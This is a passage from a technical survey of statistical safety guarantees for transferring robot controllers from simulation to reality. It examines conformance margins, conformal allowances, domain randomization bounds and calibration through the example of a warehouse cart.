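Timing can also affect the margin. If a whole encounter happens 0.2 s later in reality and the two approach each other at 3.5 m/s, their relative positions at the same moment can differ by 0.7 m, even though the closest distance is the same. Under the Skorokhod metric, which Fremont and colleagues used on their test track, this is a gap of about 0.2. Qin and colleagues prove that, for this metric, H is at most 1 plus the fastest rate at which the recorded values change. That bound is 4.5 for the cart, which gives a margin of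 0.9 m. A requirement with a deadline may need that margin, but 0.2 m is enough for the cart's rule because a shift in time doesn't change the smallest distance in a run.

Some scores don't meet the condition. If one cart follows a worker for a minute at just over 2 m and another at just under 2 m, their paths are almost identical, but their time within 2 m of the worker differs by 60 seconds. A pass-or-fail verdict has the same problem, which is why the theorem needs a distance.

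A margin can also prevent the cart from passing people in narrow aisles. In an aisle 2.2 m wide, a cart 1 m wide and a person 0.5 m wide can have at most 0.7 m between them. That is enough to meet the 0.5 m rule, but if the cart has to keep 0.8 m in simulation, it must wait at the end of the aisle.

If the manufacturer cares about only one requirement, it can reduce the margin by measuring how much closer the real cart came than the simulated one. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the real car usually stayed further away than the simulated car. A trajectory gap would count those harmless differences as errors.

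### Case studies with two controllers

Qin and colleagues tested the theorem on four simulated systems, comparing two controllers in each. The trajectory gaps they report therefore show how differently two controllers behave in a model, but don't measure the difference between a model and hardware.

The first system was a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model, which had to pass through a series of target regions. The robustness value was at least 0.31 in 95% of runs with the first controller, and the gap between the controllers was at most 0.71 in 95% of runs. The theorem therefore guarantees a robustness value of at least −0.40 in 90% of runs with the second controller, which is too low to rule out missed targets. A direct estimate for the second controller gave +0.11, so the theorem's bound was correct but too loose to show that the controller worked.

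More data would hardly have lowered the bound on the gap, because the controllers took different paths. The bound was 0.78 with 50 pairs and still 0.71 with 3,000.

One experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, compared two learned controllers that had to stay within 2.25 units of the lane's centre. The gap between them was at most 1.88 units in 95% of runs, so proving anything about the second controller would require the first to stay within 0.37 units of the centre. But the starting positions were uniform between 1 unit left and 1 unit right of the centre, so about 63% of runs started outside that limit.

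The researchers report that the theorem's bounds held in all or nearly all of their tests, as expected of a proven inequality. A real cart and its simulator run the same controller, so their paths may be much closer than the paths compared here, but the case studies give no evidence on that.

### Averages over the worst runs

Qin and colleagues also give a version that needs no subtraction from the probability. It uses the conditional value-at-risk, which for continuous quantities is the average over a chosen share of the worst runs. If the closest distance averages 0.85 m in the worst 1% of simulated runs, and the trajectory gap averages 0.3 m in the worst 1% of pairs, then the closest distance averages at least 0.55 m in the worst 1% of real runs. The real cart therefore keeps a distance of at least 0.55 m with probability 99%, because the cutoff for the worst 1% is no lower than the average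 within it.

This version can be just as loose. In a study of an F-16's collision avoidance, the aircraft's lowest altitude in the worst runs averaged 62.3 units above the limit with either of two controller settings. The gap averaged 200.3 units in the worst pairs. The theorem therefore allowed an average breach of 138 units, even though the controller kept the aircraft above the limit.

The proof requires that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. This holds for conditional value-at-risk, so the theorem is sound for that measure. It does not hold in general for value-at-risk, which is a quantile, although the paper claims it does. Suppose the simulated cart keeps a distance of 0.8 m in 96% of runs and comes within 0.4 m in the rest. In a different 4% of runs, the real cart comes 0.5 m closer than the simulated one, and in all other runs the two match. At the 95% level, the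 simulated distance is 0.8 m and the gap is zero, so the theorem would guarantee a real distance of 0.8 m in 95% of runs. The real cart keeps that distance in only 92%. The ordinary margin theorem avoids this problem by subtracting both failure probabilities.

However, averages over rare runs need a lot of data. If gaps can't exceed 1 m, the paper's formula, which has a 95% confidence level, would require the manufacturer to add 0.64 m to an estimate for the worst 5% from 1,000 pairs. Reducing this addition to 0.05 m would take about 164,000 pairs.

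### The worst possible input

Qin and colleagues' stricter definition is for unknown inputs, such as deliberate attacks. It requires the gap to stay within its bound for all inputs at once, with a stated probability. To meet it, they lay a grid over the possible inputs, calculate a conformal bound at each grid point, and take the largest. To cover the inputs in between, they add the grid spacing multiplied by a Lipschitz constant for the gap.

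The proof in their preprint has an error. They show that for each input, the gap exceeds the final bound with probability at most, say, 5%, then conclude that the gap stays within the bound for all inputs at once with probability 95%. But the gap can exceed the bound at different inputs in different runs. With 25 grid points and independent errors, all 25 gaps would stay within their bounds only 28% of the time. The proof for the gap functions of Sangeerth and colleagues has the same error.

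A valid proof would add up the failure probabilities. To keep the total at 5%, each of the 25 bounds could fail with probability at most 0.2%, which requires at least 499 runs per grid point. For the Dubins car, Qin and colleagues divided the starting states into 25 cells and collected 650 runs in each. That was enough runs for such a proof, but they would have had to use the largest gap in each cell, which would make the bound larger.

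The weaker statement, which bounds each input separately, is still useful. It covers a prankster who decides before the delivery starts where to step in front of the cart, because his choice can't depend on that day's sensor noise. Someone who watches the cart and steps out when it has drifted towards him can exploit the noise, so the manufacturer would need the stronger statement. In the Dubins car experiment, the bound of 0.82 covered at least 99.96% of runs from new starting states, against a target of 90%. This supports only the weaker statement, because each test run had a single starting state.

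Separately, their estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be too low. They pick random pairs of inputs, calculate the slope of the gap between each pair, and take a high quantile of the slopes. This bounds the slope for the next random pair, but the proof requires a bound on the steepest slope anywhere. If the cart's gap jumps by 0.2 m over the 10 cm edge of a ramp, the slope there is 2. Two positions 10 m apart on either side of the edge would give a slope of only 0.02.

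### Comparing success probabilities

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that Qin and colleagues criticise as too dependent on the task. Under it, two systems conform if, for every requirement in a chosen set, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than a constant c. If 99% of simulated deliveries keep 0.5 m and c is 0.02, more than 97% of real ones do. The manufacturer needs no margin and doesn't have to pair its runs.

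The set can contain infinitely many requirements. For the cart, it might be "keep at least x metres from people" for every value of x. The requirement becomes harder to meet as x increases, so the success probabilities for all values of x describe the distribution of the closest distance. Wang and colleagues can therefore compare two distributions once instead of making infinitely many comparisons. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether two distributions are identical, using the largest difference between their cumulative distributions. Wang and colleagues extend it to check whether the distributions are nearly identical.

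The test covers all distances at once, but it needs many real deliveries. Even if the manufacturer knew the simulated distribution exactly and the real data matched it perfectly, it would need about 3,745 real deliveries to show with 95% confidence that the real cart breaks each distance limit at most 2 percentage points more often than the simulated cart. Lowering that margin to 0.1 percentage points would require about 1.5 million deliveries. Both figures follow from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the error of an estimated distribution.

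Wang and colleagues also compared models with other models, and their results show that a simplified model can't be assumed to be close enough to the full one. A simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform to the full model in how long the engine took to reach its working mix of air and fuel. A simplified model of a power grid did not conform either. Neural networks that kept a car in its lane conformed to the slower controller they were meant to replace if they were large enough, but a small one might not.

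A single system can also fail to conform to itself when conditions change. The researchers cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road.

### Raising the quantile

The allowance method of Hashemi and colleagues calculates a set that should contain the whole real path with a chosen probability. If every path in the set stays at least 0.5 m from people, the real cart does too, with at least that probability.

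The researchers first train a neural network on simulated runs to predict a whole path from its starting state. Verification tools can then calculate a set that contains every path the network could predict from the permitted starting states. The tools usually can't do this for the simulator, whose equations may be unknown or too complex. Because the network makes mistakes, the researchers run the simulator again and record the largest error in each run, after scaling the errors so that metres and radians are comparable. They then enlarge the calculated set by a high quantile of these largest errors.

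The new method takes only one error from each run, so it doesn't need to add up failure probabilities over time steps. For a drone with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, an earlier method bounded 1,200 errors separately and needed at least 24 million runs for a 99.99% guarantee, while the new method needed about 10,000.

To cover a real system that differs from the simulator, they choose a higher quantile. For a total variation distance of at most v, a permitted failure rate of f and n simulated runs, the level is:

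(1 + 1/n) × (1 − f + v)

With v = 0.02, f = 5% and n = 1,000, this gives 97.1%. The manufacturer would take the 972nd smallest of the 1,000 errors instead of the 951st. If simulated runs exceed that value 3% of the time, real runs can exceed it at most 5% of the time, whatever form the difference between the distributions takes. The factor 1 + 1/n corrects for the limited number of runs.

As with other conformal bounds, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. This limitation matters less here because it is easy to simulate many runs. With 10,000 runs in a calibration set, its coverage in simulation would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the average.

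### The floor on the failure rate

The formula has no solution if the permitted failure rate is 2% or less, because the level would then be above 100%. A target of 2.1% needs about 1,000 simulated runs and a target of 2.01% about 10,000, but no number of runs would be enough for 0.1%. The cart's contract requires a total variation distance below 0.001.

A tighter proof couldn't remove this limit, because the difference might be the wet patch that makes the cart fail on 2% of real deliveries.

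The margin theorem similarly limits the real guarantee. If 5% of pairs can have a gap above the bound, the guarantee cannot exceed 95%, whatever the simulated success rate. The total variation inequality is the margin theorem with a margin of zero. By the matching argument behind the simulation lemma, a distance of 0.02 means that real and simulated runs could be matched so that 98% are identical, and the other 2% count as gaps above the bound. A small margin keeps harmless differences, such as a constant offset of 1 cm, from counting as gaps above the bound.

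Hashemi and colleagues' method also works with other measures of difference, some of which have no such floor. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the real distribution from the simulated one is at most 0.0008, the total variation distance is at most 0.02, but a simulated failure rate of 0.02% then limits the real rate to 0.1%, which satisfies the contract. This tighter limit requires a stronger assumption. The divergence is infinite if the real system can do something to which the simulator gives zero probability, so the assumption excludes the unmodelled wet patch.

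### Where the distance comes from

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is usually unknown in advance but say it can be estimated from data. In their experiments, they chose the distance first, built altered systems to stay within it, and checked this with 300,000 runs. At 200 deliveries a day, the cart's manufacturer would need more than four years to collect that many runs.

For continuous measurements, even this would not give an upper bound without further assumptions. The real values could all lie on a fine set of points that the simulator almost never hits exactly. The total variation distance would then be 1, but no realistic sample could show it. Binning the values makes the calculation possible, but can underestimate the distance by hiding differences within a bin.

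The method requires only that, for every error level, the share of real runs exceeding it is at most 2 percentage points higher than the share of simulated runs exceeding it. Showing this requires the comparison of distributions that takes at least 3,745 real deliveries.

An easier way to use real data is to calculate the enlarged set from simulated runs, fix it, and then make 59 real deliveries. If all 59 paths stay inside the set, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it contains at least 95% of real paths, whatever the total variation distance is.

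If the manufacturer only assumes the distance, its guarantee depends on that assumption being right. A set designed for a distance of 0.02 and a 95% target might contain only 87% of real paths if the distance is actually 0.10. Varying the friction, load and sensor noise in simulation can show whether 0.02 is plausible, but only for the changes someone thought to try.

It would be more honest to report how much error the result can tolerate, so that the customer can see what the claim depends on. For example, if the simulated cart keeps its distance with probability 99.9%, the real cart does so with probability at least 95% as long as the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is at most 0.049.

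### Experiments with added noise

Hashemi and colleagues' "real" systems were copies of the simulator with roughly 1.8 to 2.2 times the noise variance. The table shows how often the network's error on the altered system stayed within the bound. The oscillator is an unstable system with two state variables.

| System | Assumed distance | Estimated distance | Target | Coverage with allowance | Coverage without allowance |
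|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Drone | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The bound's coverage fell short of the target every time without the allowance, but was well above it once the allowance was added. It was that high because the formula is built for the most harmful change of a given size, and extra noise was less harmful than that. The targets are low for a safety claim, but the floor ruled out anything above 85%, 75% and 77.5%.

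The allowance made less difference to the final sets. For the drone, the sets contained every test run with or without it, because the calculation of the network's possible paths had already made them large. For the oscillator, however, coverage fell from 95.9% to 56.5% without the allowance.

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) makes the sets smaller. The earlier method enlarges the set equally in opposite directions, so if the network always predicts a position 5 cm too far to the left, give or take 1 cm, the method has to allow 6 cm on both sides. The new method first corrects the average error, so it only has to allow 1 cm on each side. It also uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the errors vary most, and aligns the box of possible errors with them. It trains a separate small network for each part of the run, which makes long runs manageable.

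The paper tests this on a simulated powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps. The altered system had 20% more noise variance, and the paper gives 0.04 as a valid limit on the total variation distance. With a 95% target and 10,000 calibration runs, the formula selects the 9,902nd smallest error. The paper plots runs of the altered system against the calculated set but reports no measured coverage, so we can't tell how much of the allowance this system needed.

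### Counting the real deliveries

If the bound is the largest gap observed, it takes 59 pairs to cover 95% of trajectory gaps with 95% confidence, and each pair includes a real delivery. If the cart kept 0.5 m from people in all 59 real deliveries, the manufacturer can claim a 95% success rate with 95% confidence without using the simulator. The margin theorem would give 94% with lower confidence, because the simulated success rate is also an estimate.

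The next table compares the two methods on the same claims, each with 95% overall confidence. The margin method allots nine tenths of the permitted failures to the gap and the rest to the simulation. It also allots 4 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error in confidence to the gap, because real runs are more expensive than simulated ones. Both methods assume no run breaks its limit.

| Real success rate to prove | Real deliveries, direct test | Pairs, margin method | Simulated runs, margin method |
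|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 70 | 919 |
| 99% | 299 | 357 | 4,603 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,575 | 46,050 |

Dividing the permitted failures differently would not bring the number of pairs below the number of direct tests. The gap bound has to fail less often than the contract allows the cart to fail, and the manufacturer has to prove this with real runs. For one controller, one requirement and one set of conditions, the manufacturer should therefore test directly and use simulation to find faults beforehand.

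### When pairing still pays

The simplest case is when there are several requirements, because one bound on the trajectory gap covers them all. The manufacturer could also check a new rule against recordings of the real deliveries, but each extra rule adds another chance of a wrong claim. Showing that ten rules each hold in at least 95% of deliveries, with 95% confidence in all ten together, takes 104 deliveries with no violations, compared with 59 for one rule. The pairs save some testing here without any new assumption, as long as the controller and the conditions stay the same.

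The savings could be much larger when the controller changes. Testing twenty software versions a year directly would take 1,180 deliveries, 59 for each version, while the margin method might reuse the same 70 pairs for all of them. But this assumes that large gaps are no more frequent with the new software. A version that brakes later or turns faster may rely on tyre friction that the old one didn't need, and the simulator may model that friction incorrectly.

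Qin and colleagues suggest using conformance while improving a controller, to limit how much a change can weaken its safety guarantee. Simulation can show how far the new controller's paths are from the old one's, and earlier pairs of real and simulated runs show how far apart the old controller's real and simulated paths were. Neither comparison includes a real run with the new controller, so adding the two distances doesn't bound its real path.

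Mixing controllers in the tests doesn't remove the assumption either. If the manufacturer picks one of ten controllers at random for each pair, a 95% bound holds on average over the ten. All the large gaps could come from one controller, whose gap would then exceed the bound in half of its runs. Testing a few extra pairs for each new version would reveal a fault that serious, but not a small one. If ten pairs contain no large gap, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of gaps are large.

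*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method for repeatedly updating policies learned by trial and error. Policies must pass a test on data from the real environment, and the safety guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of updates. The simulator's quality affects only how much real data the method needs. The paper reports experiments on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators. For the cart, this would mean setting aside some real deliveries to test new versions instead of relying on old pairs.

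Pairing can also extend a result to conditions that are too dangerous or rare to test directly. The manufacturer could measure gaps with dummies in a closed aisle, then simulate crowded aisles with the same margin. This assumes that the gap is no larger among real people, who react to the cart. The manufacturer can test part of this assumption by sorting its pairs by speed, load and aisle width. If the largest gap is twice as big in narrow aisles as in wide ones, the manufacturer shouldn't apply the same margin to an even narrower aisle.

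## What domain randomization does and does not guarantee

*Domain randomization* draws the simulator's physical and visual parameters at random for each run, whereas margins and allowances keep the simulator fixed and make up for its errors. The cart's manufacturer might draw the floor's friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9, the load between 0 and 300 kg and the lighting from a list, so every simulated delivery takes place in a slightly different warehouse.

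Engineers developed domain randomization to train controllers, not to certify them. A policy trained in a single simulator may come to depend on that simulator's faults, as the navigation policies did when they learned to slide along walls. A policy trained in thousands of different simulators must learn behaviour that works in most of them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes two early successes. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone's vision-based controller entirely on scenes rendered with randomized settings, and OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation while varying friction and the appearance of objects.

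Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it roughly, then choose a range for each parameter. At the start of every training run, the software draws new values from these ranges, and the policy learns to maximise its average score over the draws. Many of these policies have a memory, which lets them estimate the current parameters as they go. For example, a cart that skids slightly when it first brakes could drive more slowly for the rest of the delivery.

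### What the manufacturer can claim

| Use of the randomized simulator | Claim about real carts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| As a training aid | None, so the finished controller needs its own test | Nothing |
| As a sample from a population | A limit on the average failure rate, or on the share of bad carts | Real carts and floors vary in the same way as the simulated ones |
| As a set of possible carts | A limit for every cart in the set | The real cart is in the set, and the manufacturer has bounded the worst case |

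Treating the draws as a population makes sense for quantities that vary, such as the wheel diameters of carts from one factory. It makes less sense for the friction of one warehouse's floor, which is fixed but unknown. The manufacturer can still express its uncertainty as a distribution, but the resulting probability then depends on the range it chose.

Random draws can't establish a worst case. Suppose the cart fails only when the load is above 290 kg, the friction is below 0.32 and the battery is in the lowest 5% of its range. With uniform draws, about one run in 18,000 meets all three conditions, so a test of 3,000 runs has an 85% chance of missing this failure. To make a claim about every cart in the set, the manufacturer needs a method that covers all parameter values, such as reachability analysis.

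### What an average over carts hides

If the manufacturer makes 3,000 runs without a failure, each with a newly drawn cart, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate averages at most 0.1% over the population. Individual carts can be much worse. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches ten times its average with probability at most 10%, so up to 10% of carts could fail on at least 1% of their deliveries. The share could be as high as 10% only if the other carts never failed.

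At 200 deliveries a day, such a cart comes too close to someone twice a day. A manufacturer with 500 carts in service could have 50 like this and still meet its target on average, but the customers who bought those 50 would not benefit from the safer operation of the other 450.

A lower average failure rate also limits the share of bad carts. If the average is at most 0.005%, no more than 5% of carts can have a failure rate of 0.1% or above. Showing with 95% confidence that the average is this low takes about 60,000 simulated runs without a failure, each with a new cart.

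### When real carts differ from the random draws

The manufacturer rarely knows how real parameters vary, but it may be able to limit how far their distribution differs from the one it used in simulation. Let p(x) be the probability that a cart with parameters x fails, s(x) the density of the simulated parameters and r(x) the density of the real ones. If r(x) is at most K × s(x) for every x, then

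real failure rate = ∫ p(x) r(x) dx ≤ K × ∫ p(x) s(x) dx = K × simulated failure rate

Suppose the manufacturer draws friction uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9, while real floors are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. The real density is six times the simulated one in that interval, so K is 6, and a simulated failure rate of 0.1% allows a real rate of up to 0.6%. The manufacturer can lower this bound to 0.1% with about 18,000 simulated runs without a failure, instead of 3,000. More simulation can keep lowering a bound that is multiplied by K, but a bound that adds an allowance for total variation distance can never fall below that allowance.

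However, the factors multiply, so with four independent parameters and a factor of 6 for each, K is 1,296 and the manufacturer needs 3.9 million clean runs. K is infinite if any real carts lie outside the randomized range. If 1% of deliveries take place on floors with a friction below 0.3, the manufacturer has to add one percentage point to the bound, because the cart might fail on all of those deliveries.

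K is also infinite for a single cart with fixed parameters, because all of its probability lies at one point. A lemma of Chen and colleagues suggests a way around this if the failure rate changes gradually with the parameters:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate / probability of drawing a similar cart + largest difference between similar carts

Suppose friction is the only unknown, and changing it by 0.1 changes the failure rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. One friction draw in 30 falls within 0.01 of the real value, where the failure rate can differ from the real one by at most 0.05 points. If the simulated failure rate averages 0.001% over all draws, the real cart fails on at most 30 × 0.001% + 0.05% = 0.08% of deliveries. Establishing that average takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the limit on how quickly the failure rate changes with friction has to be established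 separately.

All of these bounds assume that p(x) is the same in simulation and reality, meaning that the simulator would be exactly right with the right parameters. The bounds therefore don't cover effects that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulator gives each floor a single friction value, randomizing that value never produces a dry floor with one wet patch.

### Overfitting to the sampled simulators

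A policy can also do well on the simulators it trained on and worse on others from the same distribution. As with the twenty retested versions of the cart, one candidate may look best only by chance, and training searches through far more than twenty candidates.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias as the best score achievable on a random sample of simulators, averaged over all possible samples, minus the best average score achievable over the whole distribution. The bias is never negative, and it doesn't increase as the sample grows.

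The bias is impractical to compute directly, so they estimate a related quantity for the trained policy:

optimality gap = best achievable average score − average score of the trained policy

The SPOTA algorithm trains a candidate policy on a few random simulators. It then draws several new sets of simulators and trains a copy of the candidate further on each set. It compares each of these reference policies with the candidate on the simulators that the reference trained on, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both. The references have an advantage on those simulators, so the average difference in performance tends to overestimate the gap. Finally, the algorithm bootstraps the recorded differences (resamples them many times) to get an upper confidence bound on their average. It stops if the bound is below a chosen threshold and otherwise starts again with more simulators.

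The confidence level is approximate because the calculation assumes that each reference policy is the best possible one for its simulators, and training often finds a worse one. If training always produced the same poor policy, the estimated gap would be zero. Repeating the check until it succeeds weakens the confidence further.

A small optimality gap doesn't make a cart safe either. If even the best controller fails on 5% of simulated deliveries, another controller that also fails on 5% has a gap of zero. The gap is also an average over systems, although Muratore and colleagues interpret their bound as a limit on the loss when the policy moves to a new system from the same distribution. An average loss of 46 points could mean no loss on 90% of the systems and a loss of 460 points on the other 10%.

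They tested the method on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. The final bounds on the gap were about 46 and 55 points. For comparison, they trained some policies with EPOpt, which concentrates on the most difficult randomized simulators, and others with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameters. Each policy made 40 runs on the ball machine, five from each of eight starting positions, and 10 on the pole machine.

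The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all 10 runs with the pole and 38 of the 40 with the ball. Policies from both randomized methods succeeded in most runs without further training. These results are good evidence that randomization helps in training, but they don't test the bound on the optimality gap, which compares policies over a distribution of simulators.

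All the policies transferred less well to the real pole machine than to the ball machine. The researchers suspect the cause is unmodelled effects where the cart's gear meets the rail, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear. They acknowledge that their method assumes the randomized distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee.

### Guarantees for new environments

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) gives a bound that accounts for overfitting. It applies to new environments, such as layouts of obstacles or objects to pick up, and assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as those the robot will meet. The designer first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces a new distribution that favours low-cost policies, and the robot draws its policy from that.

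If costs lie between 0 and 1 and there are N training environments, then with confidence 1 − δ,

average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √((KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N))

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the prior. The bound gets weaker as training moves the distribution further from the prior. It holds for whatever distribution the training produces, so the designer doesn't need separate test environments.

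Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of this inequality for a simulated robot that drove at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. They gave it 50 possible steering rules and assigned a loss of 1 to each run with a collision.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate, at 99% confidence | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
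| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

With enough data, the guarantee comes close to the true rate, but the cart's target is much higher. Even if the cart never failed in training and the final distribution matched the prior exactly, the tighter version of the guarantee would require about 8,200 environments to prove a 99.9% success rate at 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for testing one finished controller.

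The bound doesn't account for simulator errors. Majumdar and colleagues assume that they can evaluate any policy in every training environment, either by simulating it or by running the real robot. If the manufacturer scanned 8,200 real aisles and simulated deliveries in them, the guarantee would extend to new aisles, but only under the simulated physics. It would also apply only to the average performance of the policies that the cart might draw, so a cart that drew one policy and kept it could do worse.

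In a hardware test, a small drone flew among obstacles using a simulated depth sensor. The guaranteed success rate, based on 1,000 simulated environments, was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. The 95% confidence interval for the real success rate is about 68% to 99%, so the results are consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it.

Majumdar and colleagues also allow for environments that differ from the training ones. Training on 5,000 environments guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3% on any new distribution with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.0819 from the training distribution. On one such distribution with larger obstacles, the estimated true rate was 91.8%. A divergence of 0.0819 would be far too large for the cart, because it could raise a failure rate of 0.1% to 3.2%.

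### How much a randomized policy can lose

Chen and colleagues compare a policy trained with domain randomization to the best policy for the real system. Their simulator is a set of M systems, one of which matches the real system exactly, though nobody knows which. A run has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average score over the M systems and that this policy can remember earlier steps.

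The proof compares the randomized policy with a hypothetical one that experiments to learn how the system behaves and uses what it learns. Suppose this second policy loses at most C in each of the M systems, compared with the best policy for that system. The randomized policy has the highest average score, so its average loss is also at most C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real system is at most M × C. The reasoning is the same as for the density ratio, with K equal to M.

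The size of C depends on how quickly a policy can learn about its surroundings. Chen and colleagues prove that the randomized policy's loss over the whole run is at most of the order of

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as runs get longer. If any two systems differ clearly in at least one situation, the total loss grows only with powers of log H. They also show that, without this condition, no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of √(DMH).

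These formulas describe how the loss grows, but they are too loose to certify the cart. With ten possible systems, 3,000 steps and the most favourable values (D = 1 and no hidden constant), the bound on the loss is about 5,600, which exceeds the run's maximum reward of 3,000. After a million steps, or 28 hours of driving, the bound would fall to 13% of the maximum reward.

The theory also assumes that D is finite, which means the robot can recover from any mistake. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. A cart that detects a slippery floor by sliding to within 0.3 m of a worker loses almost no reward, but it has already violated its contract.

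*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) extends the approach to linear systems whose state the controller can't fully observe. It also assumes that the real system is in the simulator set.

### Narrowing the ranges with real data

Real measurements can show which parameter values are plausible. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. The method chooses the normal distribution of parameters that makes these steps most likely, and engineers then draw parameters from it in training. The paper reports that DROPO, an earlier method of this kind, transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

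The fitted distribution provably shrinks towards the true parameters as the amount of data grows, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly and the data are sufficient to tell different parameters apart. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Different parameter values often fit the same data. Suppose the manufacturer records an empty cart braking at 2 m/s². A 100 kg cart with a braking force of 200 N would brake at that rate, as would a 150 kg cart with 300 N. With a 300 kg load, the first would brake at 0.5 m/s² and the second at 0.67 m/s². From 1.5 m/s, their stopping distances would be 2.25 m and 1.69 m. The difference of 0.56 m is larger than the 0.5 m safety distance.

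More recordings of the empty cart won't show which parameters are correct. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with more data the fit approaches the set of parameters that the data can't distinguish, but it may end up anywhere in that set. They can't say how large the set is without further assumptions. In this example, the manufacturer could find the correct parameters by weighing the cart or testing the brakes once with a known load.

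If no parameter values reproduce the real system, the fit approaches the values that best match the recorded conditions. The fitted range may become very narrow and still be wrong under other conditions, so a narrow range isn't evidence that the real cart lies inside it. Narrowing the range lowers K if the real values stay inside, but makes K infinite if they don't.

*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a calibrated simulator. The first is the shift between the calibration data and the conditions of use, which randomized experiments in the real world can identify. For example, if drivers always slowed down for heavy loads, the records might make heavy carts look easy to stop, and choosing speeds at random in a closed test area would expose the error. The second is an error in the parametric model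 that no further interaction can reduce. A simulator with a single friction value for the whole building might have such an error, however long the cart drives.

Calibration also tends not to show why a mismatch occurs. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *VID2SID* that engineers often adjust friction, damping and stiffness by hand or with optimizers that reduce the error without explaining it. Their system compares videos of real and simulated runs and uses a vision-language model to suggest which physical parameter to change and why.

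### Wide ranges and cautious controllers

A wide range is more likely to contain the real system, but a controller that has to work across all of it may perform poorly on any one system. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with a single state:

next state = a × state + command + noise

The controller should keep the state near zero without using large commands, so we measure its performance by the average of state² + 1,000 × command², where lower is better. The true value of a is 1.05, but the estimate from data is 1.01. A controller designed for 1.01 is too weak, so the real state grows without limit. Designing for the largest plausible value of a avoids this, and we can use the same equations to calculate how much performance it sacrifices.

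| Value of a assumed in the design | Cost on the real system |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | Unlimited |
| 1.05 (the true value) | 112 |
| 1.10 | 145 |
| 1.80 | 1,611 |

A small margin costs 29% more than the ideal controller, while a very large one costs 14 times as much.

Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of using data from N experiments for linear systems in general. The engineer can treat the best parameter estimate as correct, minimise the average control cost over a randomized range, or guard against the worst case in a region that contains the true parameters with a stated confidence. With enough data, the extra cost of all three falls in proportion to 1/N. Randomization matches the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, if the range shrinks as the data accumulate. Their bound includes a term proportional to the variance of the randomized parameters, so doubling the width of the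 range quadruples that term.

With little data, designing the controller for the worst case can be better than trusting the estimate, because a rough estimate may produce an unstable controller. In their simulations, randomization also stabilised the system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate, but they couldn't prove this in general. They leave open what happens when no linear model matches the real system. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a training algorithm that keeps the controller stable while lowering its average cost over the sampled systems. It leaves nonlinear systems and guarantees from limited data to future work.

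In linear control, an unstable system has an infinite cost, so a controller with a finite average cost can't leave any share of the randomized systems unstable. The cart's failure rate, however, can't exceed 100%, so training on the average can produce a policy that fails on a small group of carts. If 2% of simulated floors are very slippery and driving slowly reduces the score on all the others, the best average policy may drive fast and fail on the slippery ones. EPOpt counters this by training on the most difficult cases. In Muratore and colleagues' simulations, it performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

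Guarding against more slippery floors makes the cart slower. Suppose it must be able to stop within 0.3 m, ignoring any delay before it brakes. If the friction coefficient can be as low as 0.3, its top speed is 1.3 m/s. Extending the range down to 0.1 reduces this to 0.77 m/s, even in a warehouse where the floor's coefficient is 0.6 and would allow 1.9 m/s. A controller with memory could test its brakes on an empty stretch at the start of each delivery and choose its speed accordingly, but this would work only if the rest of the floor were no more slippery than the stretch it tested.

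## Correcting simulated success rates with a few real trials

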